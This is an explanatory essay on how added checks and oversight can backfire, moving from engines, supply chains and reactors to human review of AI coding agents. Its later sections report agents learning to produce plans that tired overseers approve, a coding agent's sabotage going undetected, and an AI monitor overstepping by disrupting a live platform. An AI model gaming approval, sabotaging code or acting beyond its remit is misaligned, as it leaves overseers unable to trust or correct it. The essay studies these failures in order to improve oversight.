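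The second way to lose control is through other people's trust in the certificate. If foreign regulators and airlines would have examined MCAS closely but didn't because the FAA had approved the aircraft, then the approval replaced better checks with a worse one. The public would have lost control, even if the FAA lost nothing. Showing this would require evidence that those regulators and airlines had the staff and information to find the fault, but Boeing had kept information from airlines too.

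Based on the inquiries, the 737 MAX is a clear case of nominal control without effective control, but a poor example of a control paradox. The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General for improving certification and the oversight of work delegated to Boeing. But the Inspector General found it unclear whether the FAA's current oversight could identify the next serious risk in that work.

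## Can extra checks and stronger corrections make a system harder to control?

A principal who finds her oversight too weak usually corrects mistakes more forcefully or adds another check. This often works, but a forceful correction that arrives late can push a system too far the other way, and the added check can itself fail.

### Correcting too hard and too late

Nineteenth-century engineers relied on a governor to control an engine's speed by reducing the steam or applying a brake when the shaft turned too fast. In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell explained why a governor can make the speed swing more widely. Increasing a governor's power makes disturbances die away faster, but generally only up to a limit. Beyond that limit, they turn into an "oscillating and jerking motion" that grows until the governor can move no further.

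The engineer Fleeming Jenkin built a governor with adjustable power. According to the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*, experimenters needed it to control a spinning coil when they determined the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. As adjustments made the governor act faster and faster, it eventually began to dance and the main shaft began to jerk.

The cause is delay. A governor has weight, so it needs time to start moving and time to stop. When the engine has slowed to the right speed, the brake is still on, and the engine goes on slowing. Maxwell worked out that the swings of Jenkin's governor die away only if

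(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

Here G is the strength of the brake and Y is the friction that resists the governor's own movement. M and B are the inertia of the engine and the governor, and F is how hard an error in speed pushes the governor. If F, M and B all equal 1, the condition becomes Y(1 + Y) > G. The brake's strength then has to stay below 0.75 if the friction is 0.5, and below 2 if the friction is 1. Maxwell's remedy was therefore to increase the friction, for example by hanging a weight from the governor in a thick liquid.

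A hotel shower has a simpler version of the problem. Let x be the number of degrees by which the water is too hot. Every few seconds the guest turns the tap to remove k times the error she feels, but the water reaching her left the tap one step earlier. The error then follows the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

If the water starts 10 degrees too hot, the result depends on how strongly she reacts:

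| Strength of correction | Error at each step |
|---|---|
| k = 0 (she leaves the tap alone) | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| k = 0.25 | 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1, 1.9, 1.1 |
| k = 1 | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 |
| k = 1.2 | 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1 |

At k = 1.2 the swings keep growing, and the guest would have done better to leave the tap alone. The error dies out only for k between 0 and 1. A solution in which the error is multiplied by a fixed number z at each step satisfies the rule only if z² − z + k = 0. When k is above a quarter, both values of z are complex numbers of size √k, so the error swings back and forth, and the swings grow if k is more than 1.

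The correction is too strong only because the guest feels each change late. If the guest felt each change immediately, k = 1.2 would give errors of 10, −2, 0.4 and −0.1, and any k below 2 would work. A one-step delay lowers that limit to 1, and a two-step delay lowers it to about 0.62.

Extra checks can do damage by delaying corrections, even when they catch mistakes. Suppose a head office sees each branch's overspending a month late and cuts the branch's budget by 80 per cent of that amount. The branches' spending settles down. If head office then adds another layer of review, so that the figures arrive two months late instead of one, the same 80 per cent correction produces growing swings between overspending and underspending.

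### Forgetting what is already on its way

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) reports an experiment in which people make this mistake. Teams of four played the Beer Distribution Game as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player ordered beer from the next one up the chain and received it about four weeks later, or longer if the supplier had run out. The factory brewed its own. Each case in stock cost 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer cost a dollar. The players were not allowed to plan together. Customers bought four cases a week until week 5 and eight a week from then on.

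That single change caused large swings in orders. Averaged over 11 teams, weekly orders peaked at 15 cases for retailers, 19 for wholesalers, 27 for distributors and 32 for factories. Players ran out of beer and then had far too much. The average team paid $2,028, while a simple ordering rule using the same information and well-chosen settings would have cost $204.

Suppose every player had ordered exactly what their own customer had just ordered and never tried to correct their stock. The team would have been short of beer for the rest of the game, but a rough calculation from the rules puts its costs at about $800, well under half of what real teams paid. The real teams' efforts to control their stock therefore left them worse off than if they had made no corrections.

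Sterman estimated that players took account of only 34 per cent of the beer they had already ordered but not received. He compares this to a still-hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes. One factory manager ignored the beer he had on order and each week ordered about two-thirds of his shortfall. He placed three weeks of such orders before the first arrived. His orders reached 50 cases a week, and his stock later reached 69 cases. Another factory manager counted everything on order, and her orders varied less than those of the distributor she supplied.

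The best ordering rule made up the whole shortage every week, counting beer on order as if it had already arrived. Strong correction was safe as long as the player accounted for corrections already under way. A manager who writes a new rule every Monday because complaints have not yet fallen may be overcorrecting by ignoring earlier rules that have yet to take effect.

Most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to draw what customers had ordered, most drew a steep rise followed by a collapse, and some did not believe him when he showed them the real orders. Many thought they needed better forecasts. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) found that orders still swung more widely further up the chain when everyone knew how demand would vary, so better forecasts would not have solved the problem.

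Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly when they repeated the game, which supports Hirschman's view that people notice measures that backfire and correct them. A manager in a real company is also unlikely to forget what she has ordered, but she may not know what her competitors have ordered, and together they can build far more factories or offices than anyone needs. In the United States between 1947 and 1987, the output of consumer goods typically varied by about 6 per cent around its trend and that of raw materials by 10 per cent. The larger swings in raw materials fit the beer game, though they could have other causes.

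### Enough different responses

Even a well-timed correction fails if it is the wrong one. Chin and colleagues based their capacity condition on the law of requisite variety, which Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under this law, a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that need different responses. For example, a press photographer with twenty subjects that each need a different setting needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

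Ashby presents the law as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row, the controller then chooses a response, which is a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose no column contains the same outcome twice, so one response never gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. With nine disturbances and three responses, at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes will occur, however well the controller plays. To get the same outcome every time, it needs nine responses.

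Having the right responses is no use if the controller doesn't know which to choose. One of Ashby's exercises is about a butler expecting an unknown guest. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler has whisky, gin and sherry, which is enough, because he can give either man sherry and Mrs B gin. Suppose a footman announces the guest. If he says "a gentleman", the butler can pour sherry without knowing which man has come. If he says only "a guest", the butler has the right drinks but can't tell which to serve.

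Principals often simplify the reports they receive to keep control of more work. Suppose a head office with 200 shops can't read 200 long letters a month, so it has each shop report red, amber or green. The shops have twelve equally common kinds of trouble, each needing a different remedy. If head office gives one order for each colour, its three orders can suit at most three kinds of trouble, and at least three-quarters of the shops in trouble get the wrong remedy. If the shop managers used to choose the remedy themselves and usually chose well, head office has lost control by taking over the decision. But the colours may work very well if head office only uses them to decide which shops to telephone.

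Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's principle a "limited tautology" and warns that treating it as a general law can make designers overlook other options. Ashby says that the law owes nothing to experiment because it describes how a table can be arranged. He also describes how to get around the law by making disturbances matter less. A tortoise's shell protects it from bites and blows without the tortoise having to tell them apart. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. A shop with a spare week's stock can likewise cope with a late lorry, a closed road or a strike at the warehouse without head office having to respond.

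### A safeguard that caused a meltdown

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however many safeguards people add. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, he was concerned with enterprises that can kill hundreds of people at once. The systems he worried about most are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled one, each event quickly leads to the next, with no slack in which to stop it. Several small failures can then combine into a disaster even if each has its own backup. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

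A safety device is also a part, and it can interact with the others. A machine with ten parts has 45 pairs of parts. Adding two safety devices raises the number to 66. The parts in most of those pairs will never affect each other, but a designer has to work out which ones can.

A safety feature at the Enrico Fermi nuclear plant in Michigan ended up obstructing the reactor's coolant, a risk its engineers had missed. According to Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, somebody pointed out late in the reactor's design that molten fuel could collect at the bottom of the vessel in a meltdown and restart the chain reaction. The engineers added a cone-shaped guide to spread the fuel out and covered it with six thin plates of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point. Two of the plates came loose, and the liquid sodium that cooled the reactor carried them upwards, where they obstructed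 its flow into the core.

On 5 October 1966, fuel in two of the Enrico Fermi reactor's assemblies partly melted. Tashimo (1970), in *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work on the Enrico Fermi Reactor*, reports that the reactor was running at 31 megawatts, which was about 15 per cent of the power its licence allowed. In *Meltdown Proof* (2013), Lochbaum reports that later calculations and experiments indicated that a plate had blocked about 97 per cent of the coolant to these assemblies. Costello (1968), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, says, slightly more cautiously, that tests "reasonably confirmed" that a plate could have blocked enough coolant to melt the fuel.

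The Fermi accident meets the test for a control paradox better than the 737 MAX does. The engineers added the plates to keep a meltdown under control, but the plates caused one that would not otherwise have happened. Engineers later concluded that the event they had designed the plates for, a total loss of coolant flow, was impossible, so the plates had no benefit to offset the harm.

Other safeguards at the plant worked. Thermometers had shown since June that some of the fuel was too hot, but the staff suspected the thermometers were faulty and moved fuel around to test them. On the day of the accident, radiation monitors set off an alarm and automatically closed the ventilation ducts, and the operators shut the reactor down. The accident shows that designers who add a safety device have to consider what happens if it comes loose, but one accident can't show that safety devices do more harm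 than good in general.

Perrow also thought that the most dangerous systems, which are both tightly coupled and complex, need two conflicting kinds of control. In a tightly coupled plant there is no time for discussion, so someone at the centre has to decide the responses in advance and operators have to follow them exactly. In a complex plant the centre can't foresee every combination of faults, so operators need the freedom to work out what is happening and improvise. An operator in a nuclear plant may need to both follow set responses and improvise within ten minutes. Tightening central control removes the freedom to improvise, and loosening it makes a fast, coordinated response less likely.

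After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the industry retrained its staff and improved its equipment. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow called these steps useful but minor. He accepted that people can change the system itself, as in air traffic control, where better organisation and new technology had made operations less complex and less tightly coupled.

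### Can more guards mean less security?

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the plants less secure. He gave three reasons: a single cause may make several guards fail, each guard may rely on the others, and the people in charge may take greater risks because they feel protected.

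The usual case for more guards assumes that they fail independently. If each guard misses one break-in in ten, two guards will both miss one in a hundred and three will all miss one in a thousand. But a guard who secretly works for the thieves can let them past everyone else. Suppose that each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being such an insider, and that a single insider is enough for the thieves to succeed:

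| Number of guards | Chance that a break-in succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 2 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 4.0% |
| 12 | 11.4% |

The second guard helps a great deal, the third does very slight harm, and twelve guards are worse than one, because each new guard brings a new risk. If all the guards depended on the same floodlights, a power cut could blind them all, but hiring another guard would not make a power cut more likely. A shared weakness like this limits how much extra guards can help, but does not make them harmful.

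When guards rely on each other, security suffers less than one might expect. Ignoring the risk from insiders, if one guard misses one break-in in ten, two equally careful guards together miss only one in a hundred. Each would have to miss about a third of all break-ins before the pair did worse than one careful guard. Attention can fall that far, as it did when the clerks relied on a manager who had stopped reading their letters, but it is a large drop.

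Extra checks may also lead people to take greater risks. Suppose a museum hires a second guard and, feeling safe, stores four times as many paintings in the building. The chance that a break-in succeeds falls from 10.9 to 3.0 per cent, but the expected loss from each break-in rises by about a tenth. If the museum knowingly accepted this risk to store more paintings, it made a trade-off. The result is a control paradox only if the museum hired the guard to reduce its losses.

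*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three ideas by simulating a simple security system. The results supported two of them, including the one about shared causes of failure. Like the table above, a simulation can show that such a result is possible but not how often it happens at real plants.

In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replies that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, as Sagan acknowledges. More guards could still bring a substantial benefit. Bunn adds that new security measures could weaken guards' belief that they are valued members of a team, and cites some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that American plants had problems like this after 2001.

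### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. One was the crew of an American aircraft carrier, where jets land on a short, crowded deck.

The researchers found that such a crew can combine the two kinds of control that Perrow thought incompatible. On a quiet day, orders come down through the ranks. When landings become hectic, authority shifts to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing. Several people watch each landing and listen for one another's mistakes. They train constantly, so the people making these extra checks still know how to do the work.

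This is good evidence that redundancy and strict discipline don't have to undermine each other. It is weaker evidence that any organisation could combine them, because the researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed. A carrier also has some slack, since a pilot who can't land can usually fly round and try again, whereas an overheating reactor can't go back to an earlier stage.

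Sagan examined a harder case, the American military's control of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The weapons always had to be ready for use but could never go off by accident. In a passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he concludes that the military managed this less successfully than people had known, but more successfully than they should have expected. He attributed the problems he found to the inherent limits of organisational safety rather than to incompetence.

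### When is another check worth adding?

Redundancy usually helps, because most single faults don't also disable the backup. If a nuclear plant loses its power supply, diesel generators start, and if a cooling pump fails, another can take over. Lochbaum considers this the best feature of layered protection, although no layer is completely reliable. On the 737 MAX, comparing one sensor's readings with a second sensor's could have revealed the fault in the first.

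A backup of this kind works only if someone or something uses it. Five of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had other altimeters but didn't check them. A second check also adds little if it misses the same things as the first. Anthropic's testers, for example, mostly missed the dangerous commands that its classifier had let through.

To decide whether to add a check, a principal can compare the failures it would prevent with those it would cause, including any that arise because it adds delay or leads others to be careless or take greater risks. As protection improves, a new check prevents fewer failures, because it can catch only what the others have missed, but it may cause just as many. A twelfth guard, for example, is as likely as the first to be an insider threat but has almost nothing left to catch. An extra check is therefore most likely to backfire in a system that already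 has many, where it is also hardest to foresee how the new check will affect the others.

Before restarting the Fermi reactor, its owners removed the remaining zirconium plates and fitted guards at the inlets of the fuel assemblies where the coolant pressure was high, to prevent another blockage. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed in its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) that the guards made the plant safer.

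## What changes when AI systems do the work and check it?

When an AI system can do the checking, adding a check takes little effort. A company whose AI agents write its software can have another agent review every change within minutes. Anthropic already works this way. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude produces about 80 per cent of the code that goes into the company's programs and has become its "primary creator and reviewer". Human engineers still give final approval, but they also ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. An engineer who once spent an hour a day reading code would now need eight hours to read it all as carefully, so final approval doesn't show how much of the code anyone has read.

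### How much do people still review?

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared program as a pull request, which others can review before the change is added. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents. It found no recorded review for 61 per cent, and most of the rest had only an AI reviewer.

These figures alone don't show that people neglect AI-written code, because some projects review very little of anything. The researchers therefore also compared AI-written and human-written pull requests from the same projects:

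| Who reviewed it | AI-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 6% | 17% |
| People and AI | 24% | 14% |
| AI only | 41% | 35% |
| Nobody | 29% | 35% |

People took part in reviewing about 30 per cent of the AI-written pull requests and 31 per cent of the human-written ones. But they usually reviewed AI-written code alongside an AI reviewer, and 26 per cent of their comments on that code were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix an error, compared with less than 2 per cent of their comments on human-written code. These instructions don't show whether the person read the code carefully, or at all.

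*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) tracks open-source AI projects up to June 2026. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-written ones, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. People reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of pull requests from accounts that use automation to submit at least 300 in a quarter, down from about 50 per cent in early 2024.

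Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line. For AI-written code, the rate fell to 36 per cent of its early-2024 level. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183 per cent more code than before, and the same number of comments on that much more code would lower the rate to about 35 per cent. The 36 and 35 per cent figures come from different calculations, but they suggest that reviewers are spreading the same attention over more code rather than making less effort. Some people have largely stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

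Other studies suggest that people scrutinise AI-written code more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people took 11.8 per cent more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people, although projects accepted them faster. More rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful, or that the code needed more correction.

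Code review also misses some of what agents do, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code it delivers. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61 per cent of this group often approved at least one kind of action, such as running commands or reading files, without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 20 per cent of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

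### What developers do instead of reading everything

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversaw coding agents. Much of the oversight came before the agent started work, when developers set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

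They did most of their checking afterwards, and found it hard. One developer wanted to change something as small as a font size and spent a long time working out code that somebody else, in this case an agent, had written. Another had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the program too. To save time, the developers took four shortcuts:

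- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

One developer delivered a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they weren't able to judge Go code well. Reading every line is not enough if the reader can't recognise a mistake.

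Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Some shortcuts are sensible, since good tests find many errors that a tired reader would miss, and skimming may be enough for a prototype that nobody will rely on. One developer still read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues' decisions depended on someone knowing exactly how the code behaved. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews also concerned fairly small tasks, and an agent that works for hours leaves much more to review.

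### How approvals could make oversight worse

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their argument applies Bainbridge's to AI agents: people who supervise agents lose practice, lose track of the work and grow tired of approving it. Their new claim is that this can also change the agents, through a feedback loop:

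1. A tired overseer quickly approves any plan that reads well.
2. The agent's developer treats her approval as evidence that the agent did well.
3. Training on such evidence makes the agent better at producing what overseers approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. These plans give overseers less reason to think, so they approve even more readily.

Goodhart's law applies here too, with approval as the measure. A system may learn to pass a check without serving the check's purpose, even if nobody intended that.

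Suppose an agent can write detailed plans or short ones. Alert overseers approve 80 per cent of the detailed plans but only 60 per cent of the short ones, because they want to know what a short plan leaves out. Tired overseers approve 70 per cent of the detailed plans and 95 per cent of the short ones. If 30 per cent of overseers are tired, detailed plans are approved 77 per cent of the time and short ones about 71 per cent, so training favours detailed plans. If 60 per cent are tired, the figures are 74 and 81 per cent, so training favours short plans. With these invented numbers, the switch happens when about 44 per cent of overseers are tired. Below that point the loop runs the other way, because training on approvals produces detailed plans, which help overseers stay alert.

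The evidence is strongest for the overseer's part in the loop. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and Dhanorkar and colleagues' developers took a good plan as a sign of good work. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that agreed with them too readily, so ratings can reward excessive agreement. Companies commonly train models on human feedback, and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object.

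Tired users' approvals may feed into training often enough to change how agents present their work, but this is a conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues call this feedback loop "potential" and do not measure it as a whole. They suggest detecting it by checking whether an agent's style changes as its users tire.

Their slogan also goes further than their evidence, much of which concerns people who use AI, whether or not they oversee it. An engineer who stops programming loses practice even if she never looks at what the agent does. That loss would not be a control paradox, because it comes from delegating the work, and overseeing the agent less would not restore her skill. Approval fatigue can be one, because the approval requests wear down her attention. The feedback loop can also be one, if the approvals meant to control the agent make it harder to control.

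### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will get used to agents, just as they learned when to trust a search engine. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act and its user has to keep track of a whole plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with AI showed reduced brain connectivity, but this is weak support because writing an essay is different from overseeing an agent, and brain activity during a task is a poor measure of lasting ability.

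People adapt to some extent. Wu and colleagues cite records from Claude Code in which experienced users more often turned on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more. These users may have moved their attention from approval requests to the work itself, which could be an improvement.

However, hearing about accidents does not seem to make people more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, though knowing about a problem presumably doesn't make anyone careless. For most kinds of action, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also gave approval without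 close review more often than other developers did.

### Will better tools solve the problem?

Another objection is that overseers only need clearer explanations and better displays. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that a tired overseer may not use the extra information, and that an explanation can make her trust a wrong answer.

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for supervising several coding agents at once. The tool helps the user divide up the work, records each agent's progress and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two similar small projects, one with the tool and one without it, spending up to 20 minutes on each.

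| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Developers completed 63 per cent more tasks per minute with the tool and were much better at noticing when an agent needed them. They were only slightly better at redirecting agents and felt only slightly more in control, and both differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60 and p = 0.41).

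A developer can notice that an agent has stopped without knowing what is wrong with its code. One participant felt less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely when the tool displayed a plan. Two others said that tracking the agents by hand, though tedious, had helped them remember what each one was doing.

With only 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest gain. It measured how in control the developers felt, which can differ from how much control they had, and it did not require them to review code or decide whether to accept it. They felt no less in control while running about one more agent, so the tool may have let them keep the same control over more work.

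The result therefore counts against the idea that a better view of progress is enough, but not against tools that help people check the work itself. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including running destructive commands, without close review. This is only a correlation, and it may exist because careful developers do both.

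### Would a well-aligned system need an overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that progress in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. They say that nobody has yet demonstrated a system reliable enough to go without oversight, and that no agent can be perfect for users who want conflicting things. They add that training on people's preferences will not produce a reliable system if the raters have stopped paying attention.

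This last reply is convincing for training that relies on approval. It is weaker if a developer trains an agent on whether its programs give the right answers, since those results don't depend on how alert anyone is. Mitchell and colleagues also mention a shift towards training models on feedback from other AI systems. They see this as a further reason to doubt that people will correct the models, but it also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because tired users' approvals do less damage if fewer of them are used in training. The quality of the training then depends on the AI system that gives the feedback, and somebody has to judge that system. Somebody would also have to establish that an agent was well aligned before people could safely stop supervising it.

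### Who checks the checker?

The operator in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* faced this problem. She had no formal training in software, but coding agents built her a platform that a healthcare practice used for scheduling, payroll and other work. She could not review the code herself, so a separate AI agent reviewed each change. This moved part of the oversight problem but did not remove it, because she now had to judge the reviewer. If she had appointed another agent to do that, she would have had to judge that agent too, and so on in what philosophers call a regress.

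Several of her automatic checks gave false reassurance. Some confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If ten of 100 checks stop running and 88 of the other 90 pass, such a report shows a pass rate of 98 per cent, although only 88 of the 100 have passed.

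People may ignore a warning even when it is correct. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code.

An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the agent it reviews. In the case study, both came from the same family of models. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes a month and a programmer catches 60 of them. The company adds an AI reviewer, and the programmer stops reading. The reviewer misses 20 mistakes because it shares the agent's blind spots, and catches nine-tenths of the other 80. Now 28 mistakes get through instead of 40, so the company has gained control. But if shared blind spots made the reviewer miss 50 mistakes, and it still caught nine-tenths of the rest, 55 would get through, and adding the reviewer would have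 produced a control paradox. If the programmer had kept reading as carefully as before, adding the reviewer could not have let more mistakes through.

### What stops the regress?

The chain of checkers can end with a result that somebody can observe directly. The operator tried new features in a private copy of the system, where she could see whether they worked. She checked whether a test was any good by having the old failure recreated on purpose and confirming that the test now failed, rather than by asking another agent for its opinion. The equivalent check for a backup is to restore it and open the files.

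Such tests need little judgement to run, but somebody has to decide what they should check. Suppose an agent misreads a contract and pays overtime at 1.4 times the normal rate instead of 1.5. If it also writes the test, the test may expect 1.4 and pass. A payroll clerk who knows the contract could spot the mistake in a minute without reading any code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues thought people could ignore the code altogether if the tests captured exactly what they wanted, but that a human had to take full responsibility for the tests.

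Tests also miss problems that nobody thought to test for. In the case study, researchers compared the operator's checks with four outside sets of security standards and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. The comparison exposed the other 15, which running the checks more often would not have done.

Limits on what an agent can do also shorten the chain of checks, because they work even when a reviewer is wrong. The operator kept her agents away from the live data and released every change herself, so a mistaken review could do little harm on its own. One of her monitors, which had more power, mistook a legitimate long-running job for a failure and disrupted the platform by repeatedly trying to repair it. The operator helped design these arrangements, and the study does not show that they reduced the number of defects.

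### What carries over from human delegates?

Overload is a worse problem when the work is delegated to AI agents than when it is delegated to people. A manager can keep up with several clerks because she can usually read a letter faster than a clerk can write it, but AI agents write faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an average adult reads about five. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its overseer reads, and three agents together write about 19 to 26 times as fast.

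Lost skill and approval fatigue also carry over from human delegates to machines, because they affect the overseer. This is why Anthropic's engineers could recognise a "paradox of supervision" in their own work. Delegation can also reduce people's workload while leaving the work hard to supervise. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said that agents had reduced their workload and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

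It has not been established that AI agents have anything like resentment, so a principal can probably restrict an agent more tightly than a human clerk. Too many restrictions may still prevent the agent from doing the job.

A clerk also learns what his manager lets through, but this usually affects only one office. If a company trains an AI model on many users' approvals, careless approval by some of them can affect the work that everyone else receives. A manager has only one clerk to correct if that clerk misunderstands the overtime rule, but a model's misunderstanding may cause every copy to make the same mistake until the company fixes the model. The fix can spread just as widely.

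## Which ways of keeping control avoid the paradox?

The manager with 120 letters a day could have regained control by reading only the ten that promised money. Many remedies that researchers propose for AI agents are likewise meant to use a person's attention better instead of demanding more of it. All of them can fail, and some can bring the paradox back.

### Asking about fewer things

The obvious remedy for overload is to interrupt a person only when an action could do serious harm or is hard to undo. Several companies that build agents accept the reasoning behind this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that, in a US government consultation, Microsoft said only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, and Anthropic and Perplexity called approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

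Hospitals have tried something similar with drug warnings. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues of two hospitals whose computers checked prescriptions for dangerous combinations. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe warnings at the hospital whose system sorted warnings by severity, compared with 34 per cent at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the rate may have been exactly 100 per cent because the first system didn't let clinicians refuse those warnings.

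Sorting warnings by severity doesn't help if the labels are poor. At a large teaching hospital studied in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 warnings labelled "very severe". One combination of blood thinners caused about half of the warnings. Pharmacists who reviewed the overrides recommended a change in 3.2 per cent of cases, so the prescribers were probably right most of the time.

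*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the same trade-off for an AI agent. The simulated reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, until she catches only one dangerous action in five. Across 125 mostly difficult actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through when the agent asked about every action, but 42 per cent did when it asked about 64 per cent of the actions.

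That is a control paradox, but it occurred only in a simulation and follows largely from the fatigue Turan assumed. Even the best setting let a great deal through because the program that scored the risks was weak on hard cases. Turan also had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so whoever sets the threshold also chooses which attitude to risk to apply.

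*Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites van der Sijs and colleagues' warning against dropping all alerts for experienced people, since they also get distracted and forget things. People can easily avoid a threshold they know about. If purchases above $500 need a signature, a clerk in a hurry can split a $900 order into two $450 orders.

### Setting limits before the work starts

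Approving small actions one at a time would not reveal harm that appears only in their pattern. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the leader of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. This conflicts with the leader's view that supervising students is one of her main duties.

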